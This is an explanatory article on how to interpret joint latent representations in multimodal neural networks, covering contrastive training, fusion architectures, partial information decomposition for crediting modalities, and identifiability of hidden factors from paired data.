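# Interpreting the Joint Latent Representations of Multimodal Neural Networks

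## What a joint latent representation is and what explaining one would mean

A multimodal neural network processes more than one type of input, such as images, text, sound or sensor readings. Each type is a modality, a term that *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) uses broadly for how something happens or how people experience it.

A multimodal network might take in a chest X-ray and the radiologist's report on it. The X-ray arrives as a grid of brightness values and the report as a string of words. Because these formats differ, the network passes each input through an encoder, a stack of layers that turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. This list, called an embedding, marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. The space is "latent" because its dimensions come out of training and nobody chose what they stand for. A joint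 latent representation is a space of this kind, or a hidden layer, that holds information from several modalities, such as images and text.

The X-ray and the report may both show that fluid has collected around the left lung (a pleural effusion). Information found in both is called shared. Private information is found in only one of them, such as the exact outline of the ribs in the image or the patient's three-week history of coughing in the report. How much shared and private information ends up in the embeddings depends on the network's design and training.

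### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, trained ConVIRT on this kind of data, using about 217,000 pairs of chest images and report text. One encoder takes the X-ray, and another takes a sentence drawn at random from the report. A small network after each encoder converts its output to a common length, giving a vector *v* for the image and a vector *u* for the text. Neither encoder receives the other's input, and they influence each other only through the training loss.

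Training runs on batches of *N* pairs. For each image, the loss compares the similarity to its own report with the similarity to every report in the batch:

$$\ell_i^{(v\to u)} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i,u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among *N* reports would assign to the right one. A second term is computed the same way for choosing the right X-ray given a report. The total loss is a weighted average of the two terms, averaged over the batch.

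Suppose the batch holds three patients: A has pneumonia, B has clear lungs and C has an effusion. Halfway through training the similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| X-ray B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| X-ray C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Dividing by τ = 0.1 turns the row for X-ray A into 8, 2 and 6, so the right report gets probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e² + e⁶) = 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The rows for B and C give losses of 0.01 and 0.32, so the average loss from image to text is 0.15. The average from text to image, taken down the columns, is higher, at 0.25, mostly because report C is exactly as close to X-ray A as to its own X-ray. Its own X-ray therefore gets a probability of just under one half, for a loss of 0.70. With equal weights on the two directions, the total loss is 0.20. Encoders that made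 all nine similarities equal would have a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The next training step will mostly push report C away from X-ray A and towards X-ray C.

The formula depends only on similarities, so rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss gives no individual coordinate a meaning. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes the more general problem that different training runs can satisfy the same objective equally well and still produce representations that call for different interpretations. Adding a constant to all nine similarities also leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore end with the image vectors in one region and the text vectors in another, a separation called the modality gap.

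The loss does favour shared information. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimizing it leads the encoders to preserve the mutual information between true pairs, which is the information each item in a pair gives about the other. If the three-week cough left no trace on the X-ray, it doesn't help with matching, and this objective doesn't directly train the text encoder to keep it.

Baltrušaitis and colleagues call the result a coordinated representation and write it as f(x₁) ~ g(x₂), where each modality has its own function and a constraint such as similarity links the outputs. Every input keeps its own vector, so a hospital could embed a new report without an accompanying X-ray and look up the X-rays nearest to it.

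### Layers that mix the modalities

In a fused representation a single function takes everything at once, x = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and the output depends on all the inputs. The simplest version places the two embeddings end to end. More often each modality passes through a few layers of its own and then into a shared hidden layer. Such a layer can compute things that neither encoder could compute alone, for example that the report denies an effusion which the X-ray plainly shows. In a coordinated space that contradiction would appear only as a distance between two vectors. The price, as Baltrušaitis and colleagues note, is that networks of this type do not cope naturally with a missing modality. (They reserve the word "joint" for the fused kind. The broader usage covers both.)

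Modern networks mostly combine modalities through attention. The network first splits text into word pieces and images into small patches. Each piece or patch is a token with its own vector. An attention layer updates a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens, and the weights depend on how well the tokens match. Cross-attention updates the vectors of one modality's tokens using those of the other. After such a layer, the vector for the word "effusion" may contain information about both the word and the lower left part of the X-ray.

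A network can be both coordinated and fused. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model that maps text, images, audio and video into one 768-dimensional space and is trained partly with a contrastive loss. The model can encode an X-ray alone, a report alone, or an X-ray together with a question about it as a single vector. Models with two separate encoders cannot natively produce a single vector for the combined input.

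### Language models that take in image tokens

The third design feeds the image into a language model as if it were text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Gemma 3, an earlier Google model. A vision encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and produces a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. A linear projection then brings these to the width of the language model's own word vectors. The language model receives the X-ray as 256 tokens in the prompt, next to the words of the question.

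The fused representation here is a collection of vectors, one for every token at every layer. A 48-layer model given a 300-token prompt produces 14,400 of them, so anyone who claims to have explained the joint representation has to specify which vectors they mean.

Some models do without the usual encoder. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that converts a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete codes, which are added to its vocabulary. The tokenizer that produces these codes was trained only to reconstruct pixels, not to align images with text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that uses only one matrix multiplication to bring each raw patch of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model. Words and pixels could in principle mix from the first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit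 Encoders* by giving the Gemma model the same image with different captions. The image vectors stayed nearly the same across captions up to layer 12 of 48 and diverged only after that. The early layers seem to act as a vision encoder, though they weren't designed as one, and the joint part of the network starts later than its architecture suggests.

### How the designs developed and which ones are in use

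Work on multimodal systems goes back to audio-visual speech recognition, which was motivated partly by the McGurk effect, in which people who hear "ba-ba" while watching a speaker say "ga-ga" perceive "da-da". For a long time most multimodal representations were simple concatenations, though Harold Hotelling had introduced canonical correlation analysis, which finds maximally correlated projections of two sets of variables, in 1936. In the 2010s researchers built fused representations with autoencoders and Boltzmann machines. Transformer models such as ViLBERT and LXMERT followed in 2019, and ConVIRT in 2020. OpenAI then trained CLIP with a simplified form of ConVIRT's method on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) traces how researchers next attached vision to language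 models. Flamingo used gated cross-attention, BLIP-2 placed a small bridging network between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, and LLaVA was trained on visual instructions.

As of late 2026, the standard design still combines an encoder, a connector and a language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls designs with a vision encoder the dominant paradigm for image comprehension and lists Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and the largest Gemma 4 model among them. Four of the five Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder. These systems often contain a contrastive space too, because their encoder was trained to match images with text.

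That may change. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without an encoder at 11 sizes. The encoder-free models needed more compute to reach the same multimodal loss at every budget measured, but the gap narrowed as budgets grew. When extrapolated, the fitted curves cross at around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. The crossing comes at much higher compute for captioning and reading text in images than for science problems.

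Outsiders often have little more than a phrase to go on when working out a closed model's design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer with "native multimodal support", which would fit several of the designs above.

The labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" are not much help either. An and colleagues count LLaVA as late fusion, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) counts it as early. An and colleagues call Kimi K2.5 "mid-fusion", while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) calls it early fusion. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) instead use the terms for whether images enter at the start of training or after a text-only phase. They find that introducing images at the start protects text performance and introducing them later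 favours vision, though the vision advantage shrinks as models grow. It is safer to ask where in the network, and when in training, the modalities meet.

### Three things an explanation might tell

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of interpretability as extracting what a model has learned in order to explain how and why it produces its outputs. This definition is broad enough to cover three separate questions. They arise, for example, when a model has received both the X-ray and the report, and a pattern in one of its hidden layers is strongly active.

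The pattern might represent fluid around the lung. It might equally represent the portable X-ray machine that staff bring to patients who are too ill to stand, and who more often have fluid. To investigate, researchers look at the inputs that activate the pattern most, or they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a concept from the hidden vector.

Identifying which modality the information came from is trivial for a whole vector in a coordinated space, because the image vector depends only on the image. In a fused layer it can be very hard. If the X-ray shows an effusion and the radiology report mentions it, either would have been enough on its own, and there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

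Explaining a representation also means finding out what the model does with the information in it. A hidden vector can contain a fact that no later layer uses, so a probe that detects effusions with 95% accuracy does not establish that the diagnosis depended on that information. Testing this requires changing the vector and observing how the output responds.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The pattern could mean "effusion" and have a large effect on the diagnosis, yet come entirely from the wording of the radiologist's report. A doctor who knew only the pattern's meaning and effect would wrongly think the model had detected the effusion in the X-ray.

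### Concepts as directions, and neurons with several meanings

Much of the work on meaning starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the representation space. Nguyen and Leng (2025) state it this way for language models in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. In the simplest form of the hypothesis, a hidden vector is approximately a sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction for one concept and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. A crude way to find the direction for effusion is to subtract the average embedding of X-rays without an effusion from the average embedding of X-rays with one.

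People mean different things by "linear", however. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three notions:

- Separability: a linear classifier can tell X-rays with an effusion from those without.
- Direction: one consistent direction stands for effusion.
- Additivity: the vector for effusion plus the vector for an enlarged heart gives the vector for a patient with both.

Separability holds widely in modern models, but it does not guarantee a consistent direction for adding or removing the concept. A shared space also raises the question of whether effusion has the same direction in X-rays as in reports. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. They want every claim to specify the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature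 and the evaluation data. This seems right, and it matters more with two modalities, since a direction found on images alone is no evidence about text.

A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, say rib fractures, the word "Tuesday" and hospital logos. If concepts are directions, there are two natural reasons for this. First, a concept's direction need not line up with any coordinate, so several concepts can activate the same neuron. Second, if a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept activates at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to two or more concepts.

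This crowding works because a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so many thousands can coexist with little interference as long as few are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition, and it is why researchers now tend to look for directions instead of reading single neurons. They often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions.

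A stronger claim is that no one can reason soundly about a black-box multimodal model unless its representations are interpretable. On this view, the model's outputs alone cannot justify a conclusion about why it gave them or what it will output for the next patient, no matter how many X-rays and reports someone tests.

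## What information theory says about crediting each modality

The question of how much each modality contributed to an output often has no definite answer, even for someone who knows every probability involved.

The basic quantity is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its average uncertainty before anyone looks at X. If half of all patients have an effusion, the diagnosis has 1 bit of entropy. An X-ray that always determines the diagnosis supplies 1 bit of information about it, and an unrelated X-ray supplies 0. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* that mutual information is symmetric, stays the same under any invertible re-encoding, and never increases when an input is processed. An encoder can therefore lose information about the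 diagnosis but cannot add any.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Mutual information alone does not separate what two inputs repeat from what only their combination supplies. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) for this in 2010. It splits the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the equations for two sources, which in this notation are:

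$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

The data determine everything on the left. On the right are four unknowns, so one of them stays free. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

$$R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

which means that the data fix the difference between redundancy and synergy but neither of the two by itself.

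Suppose the X-ray gives 0.6 bits about the diagnosis, the report gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.8. Then R − S = 0.3. If no part may be negative, R can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5:

| | Lowest redundancy | Highest redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unique to the X-ray | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unique to the report | 0.2 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0.2 |

Both columns satisfy all three equations. In one, the report provides information that the X-ray lacks, and in the other it does not. Collecting data from more patients would not help to choose between them. Choosing requires a fourth equation, which in practice is a definition of redundancy or of one of the other parts.

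### Exclusive-or and the two-bit copy

In some cases this freedom disappears. Let X₁ record whether the X-ray shows an effusion and X₂ whether the report mentions one, and suppose the reports have been shuffled so that the two are independent, each with even odds. The target Y is whether they disagree, which is their exclusive-or. Given only the X-ray, the odds of a disagreement are still even, so I(X₁;Y) = 0, and likewise I(X₂;Y) = 0 for the report. Together they determine Y, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the first two equations force R, U₁ and U₂ to zero, so all of the information is synergy and removing either input loses all of it.

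The two-bit copy looks even simpler but has caused much more trouble. The target consists of whether the X-ray shows an effusion and whether the patient has a history of coughing, which only the report records. The two parts are again independent, each with even odds. Each input gives 1 bit about the target and both together give 2, so R − S = 0, and R can be anything from 0 to 1.

Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, although most people would say that each modality has 1 bit of its own. For each outcome of the target, the measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about that outcome, then averages over outcomes. Each source gives 1 bit about every outcome, so the average is 1 bit. Harder and colleagues objected that this compares only amounts of information, not whether the content is the same. They proposed the identity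 axiom, which requires that if the target is just a copy of the two sources, their redundancy must equal the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent sources.

There is also an argument that the X-ray and the report share some information, because they can rule out the same outcome. Call the four outcomes A (no effusion, no cough), B (cough only), C (effusion only) and D (both). When the truth is B, the X-ray rules out C and D, and the report rules out A and C, so both rule out C. Another measure, from Makkeh and colleagues, counts only shared exclusions like this one and gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

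| Approach | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's original measure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Measures obeying the identity axiom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All three rows describe exactly the same probabilities.

### Nineteen measures and a proof that some wishes conflict

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best. They checked 19 measures against 20 properties that researchers have asked for. All the measures share three of the properties, such as not depending on the order of the sources. None has "strong symmetry", which would let the target and a source trade places. The measure by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), which multimodal researchers often use, has 16 of the properties, more than any other.

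Better engineering won't fill all the gaps in that table. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that for any number of sources from two upwards, no PID can have all of these properties:

- Local positivity: none of the parts is ever negative.
- Target chain rule: redundancy about a two-part target (T₁, T₂) equals redundancy about T₁ plus the average redundancy about T₂ given T₁.
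- Re-encoding invariance: relabelling the values of a source or of the target, one to one, changes nothing.

The proof uses the exclusive-or set-up with a two-part target: the X-ray finding and whether the report disagrees with it. The report contains no information about the finding, so the redundancy for that part is 0. Once the finding is known, the X-ray adds no information about the disagreement, so the redundancy for the second part is also 0, and the total is 0.

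The calculation can also start with the disagreement. Neither input alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy is again 0. But once we know whether the two inputs disagree, either one determines the X-ray finding: if they agree, the finding matches the report, and if they disagree, it is the opposite. Both inputs now supply the same full bit, so the redundancy is 1, and so is the total. Reordering the parts of the target only relabels it, so the totals for the two orders should be equal, but they differ.

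This argument needs few assumptions. Matthias and colleagues show that they can replace local positivity with two weaker conditions: a source with no information about the target shares none of it, and two sources with complete information share all of it. Any two of the three original properties are compatible. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result, that Williams and Beer's own axioms conflict with the chain rule for as few as two sources.

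If every part must be non-negative, the redundancy for a whole output therefore does not generally equal the sum of the redundancies for its pieces. This applies, for example, to a model that outputs a diagnosis and then a severity.

A second theorem by Matthias and colleagues shows that, with three or more sources, no measure can satisfy local positivity, re-encoding invariance and a weak identity axiom together. The weak axiom requires zero redundancy only when the copied sources are independent. Bertschinger's measure has all three properties but is defined only for two sources. A hospital that added blood tests as a third modality would need a different measure, and it would have 18 parts to interpret instead of four. A fourth modality would raise the number to 166.

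### Synergy in a trained network

Networks can learn relations of the same type as exclusive-or. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) trained a network on pairs of synthetic images, with each image standing in for one modality. Each image has a shape, a texture and a colour, each with ten possible values. A fixed table assigns one colour to each texture. During training, which used no labels, the second image always had the colour assigned to the first image's texture.

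They then froze the network and trained linear probes to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, with equal numbers of each:

| Vector given to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First image alone | 50.00% |
| Second image alone | 50.00% |
| Both of these vectors, end to end | 50.00% |
| Fused vector | 77.58% |

Yarici and AlRegib report that the texture and the colour can each be recovered from the relevant vector, so the chance result in the third row does not mean that the concatenated vectors lack the information. A linear probe can only add a score from one vector to a score from the other, and each image alone is as typical of mismatched pairs as of matching ones, so chance is roughly what one would expect from such a probe on this task. Yarici and AlRegib also trained nonlinear networks to predict the fused vector from the two separate ones, and probes on those predictions reached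 between 59.75% and 71.47%.

The fusion layer made the relation easy to read, but it could not have created information that the images lacked. Mutual information does not measure how easy a fact is to read, because an invertible re-encoding can make the fact much harder to read without changing the number of bits.

Results on the same benchmark support the earlier point that a contrastive loss favours shared information. In figures that Yarici and AlRegib take from Dufumier and colleagues, plain contrastive training gave 100% accuracy on a shape that both images shared, 11.6% on a texture that only one image had (chance is 10%), and 50% on the matching task.

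### A score built from unique information

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, turn PID into a single percentage for each modality:

$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{U_1 + U_2}$$

The sources are the model's text and image embeddings, and the target is its output embedding, so the score describes the model's behavior rather than the correct answer. Across four vision-language models and five benchmarks, text got between 49% and 65% of the credit.

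The score is 0/0 for exclusive-or, where both unique parts are zero, and also when the two inputs are identical. Amit and colleagues check their estimates of the four parts on both cases but do not report the score for either.

The trouble goes further than these two cases because of how they define unique information. They follow Bertschinger and colleagues:

$$U_1 = \min_{q} I_q(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$$

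Here q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve how each source relates to the target, while the relation between the sources may change. U₁ is the least information about the target that X₁ adds to X₂ under any such q. If both sources relate to the target in the same way, one permitted q makes X₁ and X₂ always equal, so neither source adds anything to the other. Both unique parts are then zero, and the score is undefined in every such case, including logical AND.

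It is also undefined for one of the paper's own validation tests, in which the output is the sum of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Amit and colleagues report a split of about 50/50 for this test. Presumably their estimates of unique information have small errors of similar size for both sources, so each source gets about half the credit. If the output is instead X₁ + 1.01X₂, the weaker source, X₁, has no unique information, and the exact score is 0% for X₁ and 100% for X₂.

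The score also depends on the choice that the three equations leave open. In the table of invented X-ray figures, the X-ray's share is 60% in one column and 100% in the other.

One of the paper's experiments is hard to reconcile with the intended reading. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with "Lorem ipsum" filler, the text share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. They describe this in their discussion as an increase in reliance on text, but their table shows a fall. The filler is unrelated to the image or the question, so I'd expect a sound score to give it much less than half the credit.

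Publishing all four parts would at least show readers when most of the information is synergy. Shapley-based scores avoid the zero denominator in the exclusive-or case by splitting joint effects between the modalities by a fixed rule.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

One can accept all of this and still use PID. Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the purpose of the analysis. With Bertschinger's measure, U₁ is zero exactly when someone who sees only X₂ can do at least as well as someone who sees only X₁ in any decision that depends on the target. A hospital that can afford only one of two tests might want to know that. But U₁ is the wrong number for deciding whether to remove the X-ray from a system that already uses both tests, because in exclusive-or the X-ray has no unique information, yet removing it loses all the information about the target.

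Researchers who want to analyse a composite output piece by piece can pick a measure that obeys the chain rule, but they then have to accept negative parts. Proponents interpret these as misinformation, meaning that a source made the true outcome look less likely.

Liardi and colleagues also distinguish sources that partially observe the target from sources that jointly construct it. When a model takes an X-ray and a report as input, the two are partial observations of the disease, but together they determine the model's output. A measure suited to studying a medical dataset may therefore be a poor choice for explaining a network trained on that dataset.

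The reply is good, but it narrows the conclusion from "the X-ray contributed 60%" to "the X-ray has this much unique information under this definition". The three mutual informations and the difference R − S don't depend on the choice of definition, so it seems sensible to report them as well.

### Estimating the parts from real data

So far the probabilities have been known. With embeddings of several hundred dimensions, nobody can count how often each combination occurs, so researchers simplify the data or train a network to help.

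Amit and colleagues use K-means clustering to sort the embeddings into a limited number of groups, which discards any differences within a group. Another approach is to train a network to bound the mutual information. Wen and colleagues describe several such bounds, including InfoNCE, which comes from the contrastive loss used to train CLIP. With N pairs per batch, InfoNCE gives a lower bound of log N minus the loss, so with 1,024 pairs the bound cannot exceed 10 bits. A low value could mean that the variables are nearly independent or that the network is weak. The problem is worse for PID because its parts are differences between amounts of information, and subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the true difference.

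Another problem is that an embedding can hold infinite information about its input under common conditions when the encoder is deterministic and its outputs are continuous, as Wen and colleagues point out. Any finite measurement then reflects how much noise or rounding the researcher introduced.

Decomposition is much easier for Gaussian data, because covariances determine all the information quantities. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computes Bertschinger's decomposition for two Gaussian sources, with errors below 10⁻¹² in tests with known answers. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives formulas for more than two sources under a different definition. It deliberately leaves redundancy undefined for three or more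 sources, and its synergy terms can be negative. Its definition treats the sources as conditionally independent given the target, so two copies of the same noisy measurement would each be credited with some unique information.

Real embeddings are rarely Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues' second method, Flow-PID, trains invertible networks that reshape the data until each source and the target look jointly Gaussian, and then applies the Gaussian solver. Invertible maps preserve the true decomposition, so the error comes from imperfect reshaping and limited data. They tested it by distorting Gaussian samples whose decomposition they knew. The smallest test had two dimensions per variable:

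| | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian formula applied directly | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Flow-PID gets the ranking right but underestimates the amounts, whereas the direct Gaussian estimate ranks the wrong source as more informative. In the largest test, with sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, Flow-PID recovered about two-thirds of the total information and less than half of the synergy.

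On real data the true values are unknown, and the estimators disagree widely. For MOSI, a dataset of opinion videos labelled by sentiment, an older set of methods estimates the unique parts at 0.17 for vision and 0.16 for audio, while Flow-PID estimates them at 0 and 0.60. Amit and colleagues' score would credit the two modalities almost equally using the first estimates, but would give audio 100% of the credit using the second.

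Some of the Flow-PID figures cannot be right. Each UR-FUNNY label records whether a clip is humorous, and a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, but the four parts add up to between 1.26 and 1.45 for every pair of modalities in that dataset.

The estimates may still be good enough for less precise uses, such as choosing a model. Zhao and colleagues matched each new dataset to the synthetic dataset with the most similar decomposition, then recommended the three models that had performed best on that synthetic dataset. The recommended models reached 96.7% to 100% of the accuracy of the best available model. With the older estimator, BATCH, the range was 95.2% to 100%. Both estimators led to about equally good recommendations despite giving different values for the parts of the decomposition, so success at this task is weak evidence that either one estimates the parts accurately.

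## When the hidden factors behind paired data can be recovered

Data alone often do not determine which hidden factors produced them. A photograph of a ball, for example, depends on the ball's colour, its size and the lighting. Anyone interpreting a trained representation would like its coordinates to match such factors. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to a known ambiguity such as their order or scale.

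The theory assumes that hidden factors z take random values and that an unknown function f turns them into an image, x = f(z). An encoder g receives only x and has to invert f.

### Rotating colour and size

Suppose the ball's colour z₁ (a position on a scale from blue to red) and its size z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, with zero as the average. Now define two new factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

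This is a rotation by 45 degrees. A ball with colour 1.0 and size 0.2 gets u₁ = 0.85 and u₂ = −0.57. The new factors are also independent standard Gaussians, because rotation doesn't change a round Gaussian distribution. A function that first rotates u back to z and then applies f produces the same photographs with the same frequencies, so no number of photographs can show whether z or u contains the real factors. If an encoder outputs u, its first coordinate rises with both redness and size, so labelling it "size" would be a mistake.

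Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not, have infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, one can construct an alternative by transforming each factor into a Gaussian, rotating the factors together, and reversing the first transformation.

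They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Real data may still have structure that a method can use, but researchers have to assume what that structure is.

### What a caption adds

A caption supplies one such assumption, namely that two observations come from the same scene. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked this out for two altered copies of one image. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended it to different modalities, each with its own generating function:

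$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$$

The content c, which here could be the ball's colour and size, is identical for the image and the caption. The style s may differ between them. Perhaps s is the ball's material and the caption writer sometimes mistakes rubber for plastic, so that s̃ is an altered copy of s. The private factors are m₁ (the lighting) and m₂ (the phrasing).

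Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Both generating functions are smooth and have smooth inverses, so an image determines every factor behind it, and so does a caption.
- All factors are continuous, with a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. Style may depend on content.
- Content always agrees across the pair, and every style factor has some chance of changing.
- The number n of content factors is known, and two smooth encoders map into an n-dimensional cube with sides of length one.
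- The encoders reach the global minimum of the following loss, which contrastive training approximates when batches are very large:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big]$$

The conclusion is that each encoder outputs h(c) for some invertible function h. The shared block comes out complete and free of everything else.

H is differential entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. As *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains, the entropy of outputs inside a cube of volume one cannot exceed zero, and it equals zero only if they fill the cube evenly. The loss is therefore never negative, and it reaches zero only if the encoders agree perfectly and their outputs spread evenly. If the lighting affected the image encoder's output, the text encoder could not match it, because the caption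 contains no information about lighting. If both encoders ignored size, their outputs would trace a curve through a two-dimensional cube instead of filling it.

Training does not determine the separate coordinates, because an encoder that outputs the percentiles of colour and size and one that outputs the percentiles of u₁ and u₂ both reach the minimum. Pairing images with captions removes the lighting and the phrasing from the representation, but the rotation problem remains within the shared block.

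Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, claim only that h is invertible in the neighbourhood of almost every point, and note that well-separated states may have the same representation. For example, two content factors a and b might vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, with each pair mapped to a point in a disc at distance √a from the centre and at angle 4πb. The points go round twice and fill the disc evenly, and a smooth map that preserves relative areas turns the disc into a square. Encoders that compute this agree on every pair and their outputs have maximum entropy, yet they cannot distinguish b = 0.1 from b = 0.6. With two or more content factors, the theorem needs an extra condition to exclude such cases.

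Simulations support the main result. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to predict each true factor from the learned representation. When the factors were independent, their predictions explained at least 99% of the variance in content and none in style or private factors. When style depended on content, they also explained up to 89% of the variance in style, because content helps predict style.

Daunhawer and colleagues then generated images of objects with matching captions. The encoders kept shape and position and mostly discarded image-specific factors such as the background colour. But a caption's phrasing, one of five, could still be predicted from the text representation with 48% to 80% accuracy. They attribute this to phrasing being discrete, which violates the assumption that the factors are continuous.

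### Getting from blocks to single factors

Adding modalities can split a block into smaller ones. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if two blocks are recoverable, so is their overlap. Suppose a microphone records the ball hitting the floor, a sound that depends on size and material. The photograph shares colour and size with the caption, and size and material with the recording. These two blocks overlap only in size, so size can be recovered on its own. If colour is independent of size, it can be recovered too, as the rest of the first block.

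Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, go further and recover every factor separately, including private ones, by assuming that few factors influence one another. However, they also require each modality to have a counterpart with which it shares nothing, even indirectly through a third modality. A dataset of images and captions does not meet this condition. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering the shared block when the modalities appear only in pairs.

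Recovering blocks of factors may be enough for some purposes. *SmartCLIP* (2025) aims only for this, arguing that one concept often spans several dimensions and that a single dimension may not be interpretable. That is reasonable for a search engine, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what one neuron represents.

### How sparsity can settle the directions

Sparse data look different when rotated, unlike a Gaussian cloud. Suppose the factors are "contains a dog" and "contains a boat", each zero for most photographs and rarely active together. Nearly all the points lie on the axes. A photograph with only a dog is (1, 0), but after the 45-degree rotation it becomes (0.71, −0.71), which takes two active factors to describe. Choosing the description with the fewest active factors recovers the original axes.

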